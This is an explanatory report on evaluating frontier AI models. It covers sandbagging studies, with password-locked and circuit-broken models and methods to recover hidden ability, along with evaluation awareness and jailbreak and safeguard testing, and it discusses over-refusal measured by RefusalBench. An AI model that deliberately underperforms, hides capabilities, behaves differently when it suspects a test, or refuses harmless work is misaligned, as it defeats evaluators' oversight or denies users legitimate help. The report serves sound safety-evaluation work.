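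Taylor and colleagues ran a game between two teams of three or four researchers to test how well evaluators can spot sandbagging. The red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked to underperform, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to see whether the blue team would wrongly suspect them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without retraining any model.

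The blue team got four of the five models wrong. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three honest models and was wrongly confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release. It had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. One of the honest models, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

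The blue team also used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar but gave false alarms on other models, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The red team had designed these models to be hard to classify. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, somewhat suspected the other and did not accuse any honest model. Because the study had only ten models and one blue team, it can't establish how often evaluators would miss a sandbagger, but it shows that they can miss one even after a careful search.

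### The argument for training the model

If evaluators can't rule out sandbagging by looking for it, they can fine-tune the model on some of the tasks and measure its score on the others. Clymer sets out what they have to show before they can treat the new score as a limit on the model's ability:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
2. Sandbagging during training earns the model a worse score than trying would.
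3. When training penalises sandbagging in this way, the model stops doing it.

The score can fall short of the model's full ability, as long as the evaluator adds a safety margin to cover the gap. But if any of the three premises fails, the model could still be hiding a lot of ability.

### Whether the model also sandbags in training

A model might sandbag only on tasks that the evaluator did not train it on, as in Clymer's example of ten dangerous tasks split into two sets of five. If the split is random and the model sandbags on just one task, there is a 50% chance that training leaves that task out. The chance that training leaves out every sandbagged task falls to 22% if there are two and 8% if there are three. Random selection therefore works well when the model sandbags on many tasks but poorly when it sandbags on very few.

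Oak was such a case. In the second phase of the game, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It trained Oak on demonstrations from reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. The team had run out of time to try a demonstration of a hacking challenge. When the researchers tried one after the game, Oak's score on those challenges rose by 35 percentage points.

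Cedar, which sandbagged more widely, was easier to catch. A single demonstration from a science exam raised its score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. The blue team judged two of the five models correctly, Cedar and one of the honest ones.

| Method | Cedar (many tasks) | Oak (hacking only) | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Gained less than some honest models | 8 points on hacking | Some gained as much as the sandbaggers |
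| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost no gain | 10 points in one case |
| One demonstration of the same task | Full recovery | 35 points on hacking | About 10 points in some cases, far more on tic-tac-toe |

Training against refusals cut them almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally got worse. In some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, such training did recover hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

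Even when the training and test tasks match, the model may behave differently in the two settings. Clymer relays a concern that a model could recognise demonstrations as someone else's writing and imitate them, but still underperform when writing its own answers. Evaluators could mix human corrections into the model's own writing to make the two hard for it to tell apart. They could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

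The best support for this premise comes from training the model on every type of task that the inability argument covers. If a type has too few tasks to split between training and testing, the evaluator has no good evidence that the model isn't sandbagging on that type.

### Whether training penalises sandbagging

Training discourages sandbagging only if the model would score higher by trying. This is easy to arrange when a program can check the answers, as it could in the auditing game. It is harder for open-ended work such as research. If human graders can't tell the model's best plan from a mediocre one, the model can score just as well with the mediocre one. It might even learn to exploit the graders' mistakes.

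Training on demonstrations has a similar problem if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. The model then gets the best training score by matching the demonstrator's level. Some of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models did this when their demonstrations came from a weaker model. In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from a version of Claude Opus stronger than any of the five models, but someone evaluating the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to provide them.

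Evaluators could support this premise by showing that experts with plenty of time can produce better work than the model has so far, or that graders can reliably pick out the model's best answers. Laboratory protocols are harder to check than exploits, so a low score on protocols after training is weaker evidence of what the model can do.

### Whether training removes it

Clymer expects training to work against sandbagging, and the reasoning is plausible. To sandbag, a model has to detect that it is being tested and then deliberately do badly. If training can raise the score by removing that step, it probably will. "Do not sandbag" is also a simple rule, so a few examples should be enough to teach it, as they are for removing refusals.

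The auditing game supports this. Taylor and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a problem it had found hard. This always raised Cedar's score above what it reached with its password. They kept the stage of training that scored highest on the test, which probably exaggerated the gains somewhat.

The gains from training were also larger than sandbagging could explain. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training raised it by 35, so most of the improvement from training must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always made the same moves, so any model could win by copying the demonstration. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science exam, and the blue team kept wrongly suspecting it of sandbagging.

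For a capability test, it doesn't matter much whether training removed sandbagging or an unintentional weakness, because either way the score is closer to what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test's kind of task to remove possible sandbagging, instead of relying on detection. They still want better detection, because correcting the score doesn't solve the problem of a model deceiving its evaluators.

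*The Elicitation Game*, the 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, also supports fine-tuning. They made models hide their ability to answer multiple-choice questions or write code, then compared ways of recovering it. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked on the multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, failed on both. They also made more resistant models by adding circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing.

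Later tests of similar models gave less consistent results. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to recover hidden answers from two of Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models. Full fine-tuning gave accuracies of only 28% and 18%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. Fine-tuning may have done worse partly because its examples came from MMLU, the general exam, while the models' locks had been tested on questions about dangerous subjects. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the examples in the prompts came from the same exam questions.

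Fine-tuning had mixed results on circuit-broken models too. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built their own, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. Niyigaba and colleagues used full fine-tuning on two models made by Hofstätter and colleagues and reached accuracies of 58% and 29%. If one training method fails to improve a model's performance, that doesn't show the model has no hidden capabilities.

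The choice between demonstrations and rewards also matters. In *Exploration Hacking*, reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden skill in some models trained to resist it, while supervised training on good examples quickly recovered it. Clymer suggests that when good examples are not available, people tell the model which approach to try and check that it makes a real attempt. Developers could automate much of this by having one model propose approaches and another check the attempts. If the results were suspiciously poor, a person would write a better answer to train on.

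Clymer has other reasons to doubt that training will always remove sandbagging. If a model sandbags very rarely, correcting it hardly changes the average training score, so the sandbagging may survive. Developers may also be unable to train some abilities directly, so a model that improves over a month of use, for example, might be able to hide how well it learns. A very advanced model might also interfere with its own training. Clymer considers this speculative, and thinks developers might counter it by adding noise to the model or training only parts of it.

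### Changing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues returned to activation steering, which had failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Their method, reference-grafting, compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags to find a direction in which the two differ. While the model is sandbagging, they set its activity along that direction to the honest value at a few selected layers, without changing the model's weights.

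They measured success as the share of the gap that they recovered:

gap recovered = (score after grafting − sandbagging score) / (honest score − sandbagging score)

If a model scores 10% when sandbagging, 90% when honest and 86% after grafting, the method has recovered 95% of the gap. The result can exceed 100% if the model scores higher after grafting than it did when honest.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90 to 103% for fine-tuning. Changing the activity in a random direction recovered almost nothing. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough to find the right direction. In one model studied closely, accuracy stayed low until the activity was about 61% of the way to the honest value, then rose sharply. This may explain why smaller changes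 failed in earlier work.

Grafting also recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in three models built for programming, but only 39% in a general-purpose model asked to write code. It failed on the circuit-broken models. On one of these, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the chosen answer, but much of the model's text was incoherent. When they counted only coherent answers, it recovered 35%.

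An evaluator would need examples of the model answering honestly, and a model that sandbags on every dangerous task won't provide any on those tasks. The examples can be about another subject. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also recovered hidden answers about hazardous biology. But the examples need to come from the same kind of sandbagging. A direction from models prompted to sandbag recovered about 0% of the gap in models fine-tuned to sandbag.

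Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. They gave four models the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a reason to answer wrongly. When the models sandbagged, the activity of heads that normally work together became less closely linked. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered some of the hidden performance, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were told to answer correctly. Training small adjustments to those heads worked better. One Mistral model went from 24% to 71% on MMLU, slightly above the 68% it reached with full fine-tuning.

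These methods could give evaluators a second way to check a result from fine-tuning, and they are useful when nobody can write good demonstrations. But they require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get.

### Whether real sandbagging would be similar

In all these experiments, researchers caused the sandbagging through training or prompts. A model that started to sandbag on its own could be easier or harder to deal with. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that sandbagged on its own might have to reason about when and how to hold back, and an evaluator who could read that reasoning might catch it. But the model might also adapt to attempts to draw out its abilities, which a password-locked model doesn't do.

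Greenblatt and colleagues add that an ability hidden by password-locking may work differently inside the model from one that is hidden naturally. Their results also depended on how well they locked the models, so recovering an ability easily may only mean that the lock was weak. Because a password brings out the hidden ability in their models, these models can't be used to test whether a method would find an ability that no prompt brings out.

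Clymer is more optimistic, reasoning that if sandbagging is an extra step that training can remove, how the model acquired it shouldn't matter much. Successful tests on several very different kinds of sandbagger would then be fairly strong evidence. Results so far partly support this. Fine-tuning has recovered much of the hidden performance in models that sandbagged because of a password or a prompt, but it did poorly on some circuit-broken ones. Grafting depends more on the cause, since a direction found for one kind of sandbagging didn't work on another.

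Le and colleagues also tested a more natural kind of sandbagger, using reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. The wording of the hint varied, so the models had to respond to its meaning instead of a fixed password. Grafting recovered 95 to 101% of the gap in three model families when the models only had to choose an answer. When a model had to write its answer out, grafting failed in three of four training runs unless it also damaged the writing.

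Models can also underperform without any special training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that hints about the consequences of an evaluation were enough to lower performance. Prompts that the researchers had refined on simple arithmetic also lowered performance on complex reasoning tasks. These experiments show that models can underperform when a prompt gives them a reason to, but not how often they would come up with such a reason themselves.

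A model that sandbags only during tests also has to recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested Astra, found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

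An evaluator can check for this kind of sandbagging by giving the model the same harmless questions with and without a note that they belong to a dangerous-capability test. *Propensities Please* (2026) used such a comparison, with a system prompt that told the model to underperform covertly on dangerous tests. If a model without that instruction scored clearly lower with the note, this would suggest that it changes its effort according to what it thinks the test is for. The evaluator would first have to rule out refusals, which the note might also cause. If the score doesn't drop, the model may not have believed the note, or may have recognised both versions as tests.

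Clymer sees two limits that better experiments may not remove. A model capable of sandbagging on a dangerous task might also sandbag when researchers test whether it can resist training. Researchers also can't check whether a method recovers a hidden ability unless they already have some way to see that ability. They can't deliberately hide a skill in a model and practise finding it if no one has ever got a model to show that skill.

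## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Once evaluators have their best estimate of what a model can do, they can test whether its safeguards stop people from misusing it. Unlike in elicitation, every safeguard stays on, the tester has only the access a real attacker would have, and an attack succeeds only if it gets harmful help from the model. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to find out what ordinary users will encounter.

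If a model attempts a harmful task and does it badly, the safeguards have still failed. A more capable model with the same safeguards might have succeeded, so testers should record such attempts separately from refusals.

### Deciding what counts as a breach

A tester first needs a list of what the safeguards should prevent. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It prohibits some uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do every day but that would be dangerous if attackers did it, such as writing exploits. Fable should refuse these requests too, until Anthropic can better check who is asking. Anthropic allows much of the "low-risk dual use" category, such as scanning public systems, and intends to allow benign work, such as debugging.

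The filters also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it unusually wide for Fable 5, so that fewer harmful requests would get through. A jailbreak that only gets requests in this margin past the filters is minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the jailbreak as minor because weaker models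 found the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

That is a good reason to think the jailbreak gave attackers little. But exploit writing is in a category Fable is supposed to block, so the safeguard did fail. Anthropic published its detailed list only after the controls ended, too late for anyone to judge the Amazon report against it.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0, even if it works on many tasks. The scale is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but it doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are. A jailbreak that scores 0 today could be serious if it also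 works on the developer's next, more capable model.

The tester also has to specify what access the attacker has. Someone with an ordinary account faces every safeguard, while a customer who can fine-tune the model or use a less filtered interface may find weaknesses that the public can't reach.

### Testing each layer, then the whole system

Fable 5 has four main layers of protection, each of which requires a different test: refusal training, filters, access controls, and after-the-fact monitoring for patterns of misuse.

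To test refusal training alone, the developer turns off the filters and the tester sends the model harmful requests. Testers can run the filters on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and count the harmful ones the filters miss and the harmless ones they block. To test access controls and monitoring, testers apply for accounts that the rules forbid and time how long they can work unnoticed, as described earlier. The monitoring staff should not know which account is the tester's.

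Good results for separate layers don't guarantee a good result for the whole system. Suppose refusal training lets 10% of attacks through and a filter misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the refusal training, 5% get past both, which is ten times as many. Attackers will look for attacks that beat both layers, so testers need to look for them too.

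Testing one layer alone can also make the product look weaker than it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the product adds safety instructions, than it did without those instructions.

Testers must also read any answer from a fallback model, such as Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's case. If the fallback provides the harmful help, the system as a whole has failed.

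The developer's response to a jailbreak needs testing too. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack, so testers should also try variations on it. The choice of attacks can also make tests of monitors misleading, as AISI described in a case study published in November 2026.

Developers may exempt testers' accounts from bans so that the testers can finish their work. The test then measures how well the filters and refusals hold, but not how long a real attacker could keep trying before being banned.

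### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on plain requests | Share of openly harmful requests that the system declines | Anything an attacker does after the first refusal |
| Compliance rate under attack | Share of harmful requests that the system attempts when testers use jailbreaks | Attacks that nobody tried, and how hard the successful ones were to find |
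| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Hours a specialist needs to find an attack that works across many requests | How quickly other people could copy the attack |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Share of legitimate requests that the system declines or blocks | Resistance to attack |

None of these measures shows whether the help was useful. A jailbroken model may give worse answers than usual, and a novice may be unable to use even a correct answer.

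Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious crime usually takes more than one answer from a model. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes these jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model. If a project requires ten answers and an attack works on 20% of requests, independently each time, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is about one in 10 million. If the attack works on 95% of requests, the chance is about 60%. An attacker can retry the requests that fail, but each retry gives the monitoring staff another chance to notice.

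Wrongful refusals matter because nearly all users are honest. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A developer that loses too many customers this way may weaken the filter, so a safeguard test should always report how many legitimate requests the safeguard blocks.

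### Matched prompts in RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals and wrongful refusals together. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set describe the same task but name different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. If a model refuses one prompt in a set and answers another, the target is the likely reason.

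In May 2026, they gave each prompt five times to 19 models. They also tested 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse. Six of the models did as follows:

| Model | Refused, all matched prompts | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Difference | Refused, openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
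| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Judging by the overall refusal rate, a reader would consider Kimi the safest model of the 19. But Kimi refused almost everything, including work on harmless human proteins. To measure how well a model tells the prompts apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's *J*, which appears in the table as the difference:

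*J* = refusal rate for the most dangerous targets − refusal rate for harmless targets

A model that refuses all the dangerous prompts and no others scores 1, and one that refuses dangerous and harmless prompts equally often scores 0. Grok 4.20 came first on this measure, although it was seventh in overall refusals. Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.6 but scored much lower. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets, so Opus 4.7 could add only wrongful or borderline refusals. Of the 23 prompts it newly refused, 21 had harmless targets.

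Counting only refusals also hides partial help. Weidener and colleagues graded answers on a five-level scale: full help, partial help with caveats, deflection, outright refusal, and no usable answer. Gemini gave partial help on 64% of the prompts about the most dangerous targets. Half of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help on at least 10%. Partial help could be harmless generalities or most of what an attacker needs, so somebody has to read the answers.

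The ranking depends on whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts. Those prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote. If the formula uses the 15 openly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Grok still comes first, with 0.97, and Kimi and Opus 4.7 still do badly because they refuse so much harmless work.

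### Plain requests and determined attackers

It is relatively easy to make a model refuse openly harmful requests, because its developer can train it on large numbers of them. But an attacker can change the wording, the setting and anything else about a request except its purpose, and needs only one version that works. A test that uses only openly harmful requests covers the attempts that are easiest to recognise. It can reveal a system with hardly any protection, such as Llama 3.3 70B, but it can't distinguish a strong system from one that complies once a request is slightly altered.

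*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran on four models in July 2026. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks on the models' safeguards at random from known components, and another 500 with expert guidance. It used them to request help with causing harm in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It counted an attack on the safeguards as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

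| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Two months earlier, the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench, yet almost half of the expert-guided attacks on Gemini were universal. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. Grok 4.20 had the best RefusalBench score, and its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest of the four models to break, though the developer may have changed the safeguards in between.

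Weidener and colleagues likewise point out that Opus 4.7's additional refusals of harmless prompts are not evidence that it resists attackers better. A filter with a wide safety margin may well be harder to bypass, as Anthropic argues for Fable 5, but only testing it with attacks can show whether it is.

FAR.AI's cost estimates are more informative than a simple pass or fail because they show how much harder it is to find an attack on one model than on another. But they assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's own tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the estimates indicate how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. An experienced attacker would probably need fewer attempts.

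### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The best public evidence on red-team effort comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AISI published in December 2025. It describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, but more than seven hours to develop the new universal jailbreak that the later one required. AISI calls this a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

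The increase is real but easy to overstate. It was measured on only two unnamed systems with a few experts, and it compares the time needed to use a known weakness with the time needed to invent an attack. Even seven hours is less than one working day. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but novices can copy one that an expert has published.

Progress has also been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds. Even within one kind of misuse, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. FAR.AI found similar unevenness between versions of Grok. Among its expert-guided attacks, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable in the other four areas.

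More capable models are not automatically harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak are a less useful measure if software can do much of the searching, so testers should also report the number of attempts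 and the cost of computing.

Some later results are better for developers. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim because it doesn't cover less severe jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's zero-success results also have limits. By the formula given earlier for harmful outputs, no successes in 1,000 independent attempts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are universal. FAR.AI's components could form more than 100 million different attacks, so even if the 1,000 were a representative sample, up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The expert-guided attacks failed as well, which is more reassuring because they were far more effective than random ones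 against Grok and Gemini.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) included them when testing both models with 7,826 harmful requests. It reports that the models resisted most attacks and blocked nearly all fixed disguises, but that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successful ones. Three AI judges rechecked every apparent success, which reduces the risk of counting a useless answer as a breach. FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, therefore left out the kind of attack that was most effective in Franco's study. However, Franco counted successes on individual requests, and even a large number of these doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak.

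No published test shows that a system resists every attack, and Anthropic thinks full resistance is probably impossible for any model. Safeguards can still be useful if they delay misuse. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous capability and can prepare before criminals can easily use it.

To make results comparable, testers should record how many people took part, what they knew beforehand, what access they had, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and what they spent. They should also say whether a successful attack was new or already public. If they found no successful attack, the hours they worked are only a lower bound on the time an attacker would need.

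### Tools and signs of a test

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the harmful tasks from AgentHarm under several conditions. In one, the model could only answer in words. In another, it could see the relevant tools but still had to answer in words. In a third, the researchers instructed it to use the tools.

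Every model refused less often when told to use tools than in plain conversation. The drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the tasks in conversation, 55% when it was shown the tools but not told to use them, and 10% when told to use them. Gemma-4-12B changed least, from 94% to 78%. Telling a model to act as an agent without showing it any tools made little difference to how often it refused.

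These are fairly small models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. An AI judge scored the conversations, while a program that looked for the relevant tool calls scored the tests with tools, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a drop of 84 points is too large for scoring alone to explain. A model's refusal rate in conversation only weakly predicted its refusal rate with tools. If a product has web search, a command line or access to email, testers need to attack it with those tools available.

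Models may also refuse more often when their reasoning includes remarks about being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts and checked its reasoning for such remarks. It refused 35% of the time when there were none, 43% when the remarks were about the user testing its ability, and 80% when they were about the user testing its safety.

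Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the most blatant ones could lead the model both to refuse and to remark on safety tests. When every prompt counts equally, the gap between responses with no remark and those with a remark about safety narrows from 45 points to 35. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks of both kinds into the model's reasoning. This changed the compliance rate, but their paper is inconsistent about whether it rose or fell, so the effect of the remarks themselves is unclear.

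Across all the runs, the model refused 45% of the time, ten points more than in the runs where it didn't mention being tested. If awareness of the test caused that difference, the 45% figure overstates how often the model would refuse an attacker. The overstatement would probably be smaller on ordinary test questions, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose prompts that made the model mention tests unusually often.

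Testers can make their requests look more like real ones. If they can read the model's reasoning, they can also report separate refusal rates for cases where it shows signs of suspecting a test and cases where it doesn't. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so even the lower rate could overstate how often it refuses real requests.

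## Combining the capability result with the safeguard result

After both kinds of test, an evaluator knows roughly what a model can do without safeguards and how often attackers get dangerous help from it with the safeguards on. A developer needs both results to decide on a release, since how reassuring a refusal rate is depends on what the model can do.

### Four cases

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability, and by whether the protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Each combination leads to a different decision:

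| | Strong refusal | Weak refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release in any form, including the weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a hosted product with restrictions, but not with public weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

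If a model is dangerous but refuses reliably, the developer has to protect the weights from theft and needs highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune the model. If a model is harmless but refuses poorly, theft matters less, and the developer can concentrate on improving refusals.

The top row is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. A model's column depends on how the tester measured refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all plain harmful requests but complied under many attacks, so a model belongs in the left column only if its safeguards held under attack. Bowen and colleagues ask developers to report attack tests as well as refusal rates, but their own case study included no attacks.

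### A case study from 2025

They applied the scheme to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which have long since been replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, as a proxy for ability. The questions are harmless enough that the models almost never refused them.

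To measure refusal, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be weapon maker might send. They kept the 39 requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and an automated judge scored the answers.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
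| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a short version of the study, sets the limits at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and calls them arbitrary. By those limits, GPT-4o was dangerous and poorly protected, while o1 was dangerous but perhaps safe as a hosted product. The other two models might have been safe even with public weights. With an accuracy limit of 80%, all four might have been fit for release, though GPT-4o would still have needed better safeguards.

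The study is a useful illustration of the method but weak evidence about the models. Five compliant answers out of 39 is 13%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, so even the models that seemed well under the 20% limit might have been over it. A score on multiple-choice questions is also a poor reason to publish a model's weights, since it doesn't measure how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

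### Whether one good argument is enough

A developer might object that a safety case needs only one sound argument. If tests show that the model can't cause the harm, testing whether it refuses seems wasteful, and if the safeguards hold, it may not matter what the model could do without them.

Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should guide a developer's strategy as well as support a release. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether the safeguards work before a more capable successor depends on them. Testing the capability of a well-protected model shows how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed. In their case study, a company that set the accuracy limit at 80% and tested only capability would have released GPT-4o without learning that it complied with half of the dangerous requests.

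That reply is about planning, but a developer also has a reason to make both arguments for the release at hand, because neither is ever certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability test missed a dangerous skill and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. If the two are unrelated, the chance of releasing a dangerous model without working safeguards is 2%. A developer that never tested the safeguards has no basis for the 20% estimate, so it can claim only the 10% figure.

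A drawback of the second test is that building a helpful-only model just for evaluation creates another dangerous model that somebody could steal. Bowen and colleagues think strict limits on access can address this risk, which is plausible for a large developer that already has to guard its other models.

### The safety gap

Evaluators can also combine the two results into a single number. Dombrowski and colleagues use their measure of effective dangerous capability, accuracy times compliance rate, to compare a model before and after someone removes its safeguards:

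safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

In five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but made the models much more willing to answer dangerous biology requests. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The original 70B model was an exception, complying much more often than the other originals.

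If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests once modified, their effective capabilities would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, effective capability stayed below 0.05 for most sizes and didn't rise with size, because the larger models were more capable but also refused more requests. Someone who tested only the original models would have wrongly concluded that the 405B model was no more dangerous than the 1B model, even though anyone can download and modify the weights.

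Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models followed the same pattern. Both families had fairly simple safeguards, so the gap might be smaller for models trained to resist modification.

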